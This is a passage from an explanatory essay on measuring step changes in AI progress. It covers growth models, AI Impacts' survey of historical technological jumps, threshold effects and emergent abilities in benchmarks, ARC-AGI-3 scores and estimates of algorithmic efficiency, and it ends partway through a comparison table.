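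Productivity data offer another reason to take thin tails seriously. In *Is Growth Additive*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by fixed amounts instead of fixed percentages. An exponential tail with an exponentially growing number of draws would produce that pattern, but so would other mechanisms. The finding also conflicts with the premise of Kortum and Charles Jones, who both set out to explain steady exponential growth.

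### AI as a guide to the search

If testing is the bottleneck, good predictions of which combinations will work are valuable. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) added combinations to Jones's growth model and studied how AI could raise the rate of discovery through such predictions. Separate parameters control how much existing knowledge each researcher can draw on, how quickly the easy finds run out and how easily researchers form teams. They assume, rather than derive, that additional combinations eventually stop yielding more ideas, which rules out explosive growth.

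In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the same three economists modelled the search test by test. An AI system ranks the candidates, and scientists run costly tests in that order. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, scientists who test at random find the first after 91 tests on average. If the ranking places all ten among the top hundred, they need about nine. The ranking brings discoveries forward but adds none to the pool, so discovery may slow once scientists have tested the best candidates. In *Superhuman Science*, the economists found that better predictions can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

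### How feedback affects frequency and size

Feedback from knowledge into research mainly makes new records more frequent, while the tail of the distribution determines how large each record is. This is an inference from the models combined, not a result of any one of them.

If better tools let every researcher test twice as many ideas per year, records at first come twice as fast, but a new record still has the same chance of doubling the old one. Under a Pareto tail, that chance is 2^(−α). With the same tail, the distribution of percentage gains also stays the same if knowledge improves the ideas themselves. Doubling the quality of every possible idea makes the next idea 2^α times as likely to beat the current record, which has the same effect as testing 2^α times as many ideas.

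An exponential tail is an exception. With such a tail, doubling the quality of every idea also doubles the average gain from a record. Such feedback could keep percentage gains from shrinking as a field matures.

When measurements are far apart, several records in quick succession can look like one large record. At α = 3, an average record improves quality by about 40%, so six records between two annual measurements multiply it by more than seven. The chance that any one record is that large is about 1 in 400. Both cases produce the same jump on a yearly chart, but only the six records suggest that research has sped up. Telling the two apart requires knowing which discoveries produced the jump.

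### Two readings of economic history

Long-run economic history is similarly hard to interpret. Farming and industry each brought far faster growth than before. They may have been separate changes in the growth rate or parts of a single accelerating curve.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) to two million years of estimated world output. Each mode expanded output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. A fast mode can begin long before anyone notices it. If one activity produces 1,000 units and doubles every century, while another produces 1 unit and doubles every year, the second barely affects the total at first but catches up within about ten years.

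Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and growth a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks. The evidence is weak because the history contains only two transitions between modes.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a single process, feedback between population and technology, which implies that the population's growth rate was proportional to its size over most of history. Jones later built this feedback into his model of the very long run. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from each other, those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change. The growth rates below are calculated from the population estimates Kremer used, as listed in DeLong (1998).

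| Period | Population, in millions | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% |

Population growth clearly accelerated, but its rate was only roughly proportional to the size of the population. Relative to population size, the rate was about six times as high in the millennium before AD 1 as in the millennium after it.

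Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, allowed for such irregularities by adding random shocks to an accelerating curve. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On his charts, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small, gradual swings around the trend. The exponent includes feedback through population and capital as well as ideas, so it does not imply a φ above 1.

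Extrapolating the fitted model gives infinite world output, with a median date of 2047. If the model is right, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman notes that this projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

Both readings rest on weak evidence for most of the period they cover. One population estimate for around 5000 BC is about eight times the others. Researchers also share much of the same data. Hanson modified DeLong's output series, and DeLong took his population figures from Kremer. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions Roodman's model predicts, but only about a fifth should fall there if the model's shocks are the right size. One possible reason is that estimates of the distant past are smoother than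 the events were.

The recent data are much better, and they fit the single curve badly. By 2020 the world's population had more than doubled since 1950 but was growing by only about 1% a year, and American output per person had grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* finds both the acceleration and its end consistent with diminishing returns to research, because growth in such models accelerates only while higher output leads to more people. Roodman is less sure that the steady growth will last, and thinks it could be a temporary departure from the accelerating curve or the start of a slowdown.

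## What counts as a step change

Hanson and Roodman used much the same data but expected different trends, so they disagreed about how unusual the arrival of farming and industry was. Any claim that AI has suddenly advanced also depends on which trend was expected.

A step change is a sudden departure from the earlier trend of a stated measure. It can be a level jump, in which one advance equals an unusually large amount of past progress and the old rate may then resume, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. A threshold effect looks much the same on a chart of test scores, but the underlying ability improves smoothly, and the score shoots up when that ability passes the point at which the test becomes solvable.

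The invented series below contains all three. Ability is in arbitrary points. The test score follows the S-shaped formula used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a difficulty of 11.5 and a steep slope of 4.

| Year | Ability | Gain in ability | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 0.2% |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 100% |
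| 6 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 22 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 26 | 2 | 100% |

The threshold effect occurs in year 2, when the score rises from 12% to 88% even though ability rises by only the usual 1 point. There is a level jump in year 4 and a slope change in year 7. Someone who followed only the test scores would report a breakthrough in year 2 and nothing afterwards. Even someone with the ability column would need at least one more observation after year 7 to identify the slope change, because that year's 2-point gain might be a small level jump.

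### Years of past progress

A level jump can be expressed as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this unit in a survey of past technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years elapsed

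Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year until five years ago, when it stood at 600, and it now stands at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. In the invented series, year 4 brought five years of progress in one, so the jump is four years.

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. If the measure had instead been growing by a third of a percent a year, the rise from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the jump would be 81 years. The choice of trend makes little difference here because the rise is small compared with the level. It makes a large difference for a rise to 6,000, where the jump is about 2,700 years on the linear trend and 690 on the exponential.

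Some trends fit neither shape. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, had roughly six times the volume of its largest rival. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, it was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in the tonnage of British warships. But a hyperbola fits the warship data better, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of that curve. That was the largest jump possible, because the hyperbola reached infinity 11 years later. Ships of unlimited size never appeared, so the curve that fit past data better still predicted later ship sizes poorly.

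Widely spaced observations can also make a change of rate look like part of a jump. Someone who measured the invented series only in years 0, 3 and 9 would see ability go from 10 to 13 to 26. The last rise equals 13 years of progress at the earlier rate but took six years, so it looks like a jump of seven years. Four of those years come from the real level jump and three from the slope change, but the three observations aren't enough to separate them. AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years so that a long pause followed by the expected progress does not count as a jump. This subtraction can't recover a change of rate that happened between two observations.

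### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 20 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. (The introduction to a summary post by Grace (2020), one of the investigators, gives 37.) It classes a jump as large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years. A jump is robust if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps.

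| Event | Measure | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
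| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

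Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a 1957 launch of pellets into space and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events departed from a best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear to make the departures surprising.

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump on the list. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to nearly twice, or about two doublings. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, eleven more doublings, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, and over 3,000 years under the other trends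 it tried. It attributes the size of the jump more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies than to the chain reaction.

By 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT. Potency had doubled ten more times in fifteen years, whereas each earlier doubling had taken about five centuries, so the slope changed along with the jump in level. This alone doesn't show that knowledge was compounding, because spending had also risen enormously. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars.

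Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend on one measure, but they may not have improved explosive power per dollar in 1945. An additional bomb of the early type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. The figure rises to about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, also in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive material, and AI Impacts found no long price series from which to calculate a trend.

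The jump in transatlantic travel speed came instead from the switch from ships to aeroplanes. Ships held the record until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, and describes the aeroplane as a relatively fundamental change in the means of crossing.

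Aircraft speed had improved steadily, without a jump. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But it could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed did not affect the transatlantic record. When range became sufficient, the record reflected all of that improvement at once. This is a threshold effect outside of tests, and it shows that such effects can matter a great deal without a sudden change in the underlying technology, because people could now cross the ocean four times as fast.

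### How far the survey carries over to AI

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, and then chose measures that seemed likely to contain one. Large, robust jumps appeared in 32% of the trends and accounted on average for 14% of total progress. Because of this selection, AI Impacts offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It also examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would bias the frequencies downward.

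Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in technical quantities, such as the energy of particle accelerators. The features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, compared with 1.0 for the technical quantities. This may be because few people were trying to maximise the features. The speed of Atlantic liners, which shipping companies did compete over, rose in small steps.

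Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of trend, though only two years of earlier results were available.

Those findings are weaker than they sound, because AI improves so much in ten years. The estimated 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms for language models between 2014 and 2023 works out at about threefold a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require a single method that cut training compute by a factor of about 59,000, and the factor for a hundred-year jump would have 48 digits. A method that cut compute by a factor of 1,000 would be an extraordinary discovery, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump, because it equals only about six years of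 progress. Measuring jumps in years makes the same multiplier look smaller in a fast-moving field. For AI, the multiplier itself is more informative when given with the past rate of growth.

Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the survey's 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature of superconduction, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 1987 discovery. If the relationship is real, a level jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Sparse data might explain part of it, because when the growth rate changes between observations, the next observation looks like a level jump.

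### Whether general AI would be an exception

The survey was meant to help judge whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will arrive in a jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviews eleven arguments for a jump and finds none of them convincing, but considers the question open.

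Two of the arguments come from biology. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes after a short period of separate evolution, and the main difference may be brain size, so a modest increase in the size of an AI system might bring a disproportionate gain. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so its path is weak evidence of what happens when people aim at those abilities directly. Human success may also come more from language and shared knowledge than from individual brains. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it.

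Another possibility is that general intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, which researchers would find all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. This is a fair statement of the base rate, but nuclear weapons are an exception, because the discovery of one new physical process led to an enormous jump.

Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run many copies of it, as with any software. AI Impacts points out that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already exists in many copies. By this argument, copying can magnify a jump but can't cause one. That seems right for current AI, since each new model has a widely used predecessor.

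Several arguments involve thresholds. To replace a person outright, an AI system must match that person at every skill the job needs, and by the time it does so at its worst skill, it may be far better at the others. AI Impacts replies that people can use an AI system for the parts it does well long before it can do the whole job, but acknowledges that this doesn't always work. A human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that can't drive safely. Similarly, aircraft before 1919 were faster than ships but couldn't cross the Atlantic.

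A technology that improves smoothly might also become far more valuable once it passes some threshold. AI Impacts imagines a gun that is a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will spend heavily to reach that speed, so the better gun will also be much more expensive, and value for money will rise smoothly even though bullet speed jumps. The costs of the first nuclear weapons fit this pattern. This argument works only if developers can see the threshold coming and can get closer to it by spending more.

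The remaining major argument is that AI will help to improve AI. AI Impacts notes that this feedback would, strictly speaking, be an acceleration rather than a jump, and that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate. AI Impacts would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the feedback pointed to very fast growth.

AI Impacts weighs all these arguments against a base rate that it calls extremely low, citing about five verified jumps of more than ten years. The 2020 count included 15 events with robust jumps of that size, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Believing in an exception therefore requires somewhat less evidence than AI Impacts assumes in its review of the arguments.

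### Threshold effects in test scores

Many AI tests give credit only for a complete and correct result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an error at any step ruins it, and errors are independent. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of success is (1 − ε)²⁰. The table also shows the chance of success on a 100-step task and the task length at which that chance is 50%.

| Error per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length with 50% success |
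|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |

If developers halve the error rate every year, the first four rows show four successive years. The 20-step score rises by 24 points, 24 points and then 17. The 100-step score barely moves in the first year and then climbs by 7 and 20 points, which could be mistaken for a breakthrough. The last column doubles every year, as expected when errors halve. Errors fall at the same rate throughout these four years, even when a score seems to take off or level out. In the final row, errors fall by only a fifth, and the 20-step score rises by 4 points.

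The calculation would be misleading for a system that can notice and repair its own mistakes, because an error would no longer ruin the task. If a system suddenly gained that ability, its success on long tasks could jump even if it made errors just as often.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, states the general case. A model of scale s has a continuous score Z, and the test reports only the probability that Z exceeds some threshold τ:

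A(s) = P(Z > τ)

If Z = a · log s + b, then A jumps from 0 to 1 as Z passes τ, even though Z has no break.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in the early years of large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a range of tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 of them, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

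Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. Exact-match accuracy, for instance, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it behaves like the 20-step task. When they used continuous scores, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, most of the curves became smooth.

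That explanation covers many, but not all, of the reported jumps. The 2025 survey lists tasks on which performance rose sharply even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the critique on two large multiple-choice exams. It compared models by pretraining loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a continuous measure of prediction error all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, so the turning point appeared even with continuous scores. Such a point could be a leap in performance or only a change in slope, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

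### Abilities that models learn abruptly

Newer experiments have shifted the dispute from how models are scored to how they are trained. Most studies of scale train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating models that had learned a general method from those that had not.

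As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model of each size can see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough on the same task, depending on the seeds. There was also a real minimum depth and width, below which no model could do the task. The two clusters appeared abruptly once models reached that minimum, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded.

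To check whether the scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single character of the answer. The clusters remained. They also found a similar split in an existing language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They reset its last layers 80 times with different random seeds, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies relearned how to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. A version three times as large relearned the format every time.

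Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in a training run when a model learns a task. They used public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained with ten seeds at each size and saved every 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next item stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump happened at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. Probability is a continuous score, so a pass mark can't explain the jump.

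The experiment also suggests that a change in attention patterns caused the leap. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine which earlier parts of the text affect its next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. In artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern, pushing a model towards it made learning almost immediate, even in a case where an unaided model had made no progress in 10,000 steps.

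Some abilities, then, appear abruptly under any reasonable score, at least in small models on elementary tasks. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether this is also true of larger models and more sophisticated abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, but again in small models.

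Each of these sudden gains happened during training with a fixed method, so none of them required a sudden advance in research or raised algorithmic efficiency. Overall progress can still be smooth, because a model that learns thousands of separate skills at different times will improve smoothly on average. A jump on a single narrow test is therefore much weaker evidence of a step change in AI than a jump in a measure that combines many tests.

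### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, and humans can solve all of them. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that the highest-scoring frontier model at the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees and remembers. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

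The three like-for-like scores span less than six months, and whether September's was ahead of the trend depends on the scale. The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month from March to July. Another six weeks at that rate gives 40%, so on a linear trend Astra was about three months early. A constant monthly multiplier predicts an impossible 121%, so an exponential trend makes no sense for a score with a ceiling.

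A third option is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure, which would rise in a straight line if ability improved steadily and the test followed an S-shaped curve. Extending the March-to-July trend on that scale gives 66% for September, close to Astra's actual score of 62.7%. Steady improvement through the test's range of difficulty could therefore have produced all three scores, but this isn't proof that it did, because nobody has shown that ARC-AGI-3 scores follow such a curve.

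Under AI Impacts' rules, the July score could not count as a jump, because a trend requires at least two earlier observations. The September score has two, but a single interval is a weak basis for an expected rate. The scores also can't show a slope change, because the benchmark has no earlier history and the first score was close to zero. The models' abilities may have been rising for years while they would all have scored almost nothing. Frontier systems did go from failing nearly all of this test to passing most of it within half a year. That is an important fact about what they can do, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better methods, more compute or training aimed at tasks of this kind.

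The two September results differ for another reason, which is the harness. The standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats its result as the comparable one. The second harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two results is larger than the entire rise from March to September, although that comparison is fragile because a few more failures near 100% would shrink the gap considerably. Better context management may be a real advance in what a complete system can do, but a chart that placed 99.9% after 30.16% would make a change of harness look like six weeks of progress in models. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for improvement, so later models could be far more capable without scoring visibly higher on that harness.

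## How gains in algorithmic efficiency are measured

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the compute that older and newer methods need for the same result. A ten-year jump in efficiency equals a factor of about 59,000 only if better algorithms normally bring a threefold gain each year. That rate is an estimate, and later estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

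### The compute-equivalent gain

The unit for such comparisons is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement without the new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained by the old method with compute C.
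2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained by the new method with the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Each model has to make the best use of its compute, because a wasteful baseline would make the new method look better than it is.

Suppose a model's loss in predicting text follows the curve L = 1.7 + 0.80 · C^(−0.15) under the old method and L = 1.7 + 0.68 · C^(−0.15) under the new one, where C is training compute in units of 10²² operations. The 1.7 is irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes.

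| Training compute (10²² operations) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

With 10²² operations, the new method lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.38. To reach 2.38, the old method needs (0.80/0.68)^(1/0.15), or about 2.95, times as many operations, so the gain is 2.95. The gain is the same at every scale because the two curves have the same exponent.

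The new method cut the reducible part of the loss by only 15%, but loss falls so slowly as compute rises that the old method would need three times the compute to match it. If the scaling exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the old method would need five times the compute. A small error in the measured exponent therefore causes a large error in the estimated efficiency gain.

An exact comparison is often unavailable. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

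These gains can be limited to certain tasks. Training a model on human examples and preferences improved its instruction following as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 3,900 would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. The measure also leaves out the compute needed to run a model. One method generates 100 solutions to a problem and submits the one that a second model rates highest. On a mathematics test, this was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

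### Retraining to a fixed target

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, compares the compute that old and new networks need to reach the same accuracy. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They trained public versions of later networks and noted when each one matched AlexNet. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

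EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. A factor of 44 over seven years is about 1.7 times a year, or a doubling roughly every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware became about 11 times as efficient under Moore's law.

This method's strength is that every figure comes from an actual training run, but the results still depend on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much later networks change at each training step. This often made the networks look two to four times as efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

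The choice of target affects the estimate even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved. For 60% accuracy on the first guess, it halved every 7.7 months, which means efficiency grew about threefold a year. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold growth a year. Only very recent models could reach 88%, so the second figure comes from a short history and is weak evidence of the field's general pace.

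### Fitting a scaling law to published models

Retraining hundreds of language models would be expensive, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* used published results. It started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A model from 2022 thus behaves like a larger model from 2016 trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so adding the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data gives the growth rate of effective compute due to better methods.

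The researchers fitted about 90 versions of this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and checked how well each version predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, which people usually round to threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, gives the same central estimate but an interval of 1.5 to 64 after a data update.

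The same approach can measure the gain from a single invention. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress.

### Inferring efficiency from capability scores

Loss on a standard text does not measure what people want from a model, and it misses everything developers do after pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used its combined benchmark scores instead. In its equation C = k log F + b, b represents the quality of the algorithms.

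Ho and colleagues estimated k, the return to compute, from the LLaMA families because models built with the same recipe should differ in capability only because of compute. With k fixed at its average of 0.168, they could calculate b for any model with a known score and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

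This figure is sensitive to k because it is calculated by dividing by k. The same rise in b would mean a gain of 4.4 times a year at k = 0.20 and 12 times a year at k = 0.12, and both values of k come from model families in the paper. The paper's intervals for the separate families together run from 1 to 50 times a year. As a cross-check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. These comparisons gave yearly reductions in compute of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10.

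*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon measure. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. Horizons have grown faster than this relationship would predict from the growth in training compute, and the paper attributes the difference to algorithms. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Like the work of Ho and colleagues, the paper estimates the return to compute from very few model families, and it cautions against generalising from them.

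### Catching up with the frontier

The compute needed for a given capability can fall much faster than the best systems improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, treats these as separate rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms would raise the best attainable capability at a given level of compute.

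Unlike the leader, followers know that the capability is attainable and can train on text from the leader's model. Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, scores and compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers must estimate what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

The analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a subjectively weighted average, rounded to 60 in the title. Overall, the analyst expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

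The higher figure, a weighted average of 57-fold a year, depends heavily on one level. The full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, lists compute at that level as falling 30,000-fold a year, a rate based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25 while the median stays near 16, so the median is the better summary.

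A critic in the discussion below the post first attributed the result to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to offset inefficient methods. When the analyst removed both, the figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stood, including that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute. The critic still agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall at one capability level over the next year.

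### The estimates compared

Ho's essay for Epoch AI tries to cover all training compute, including post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and presents the figure as a judgement that could easily change. The table includes the 2024 estimate for comparison.

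| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | What it covers | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | Pretraining only | Average over published models |
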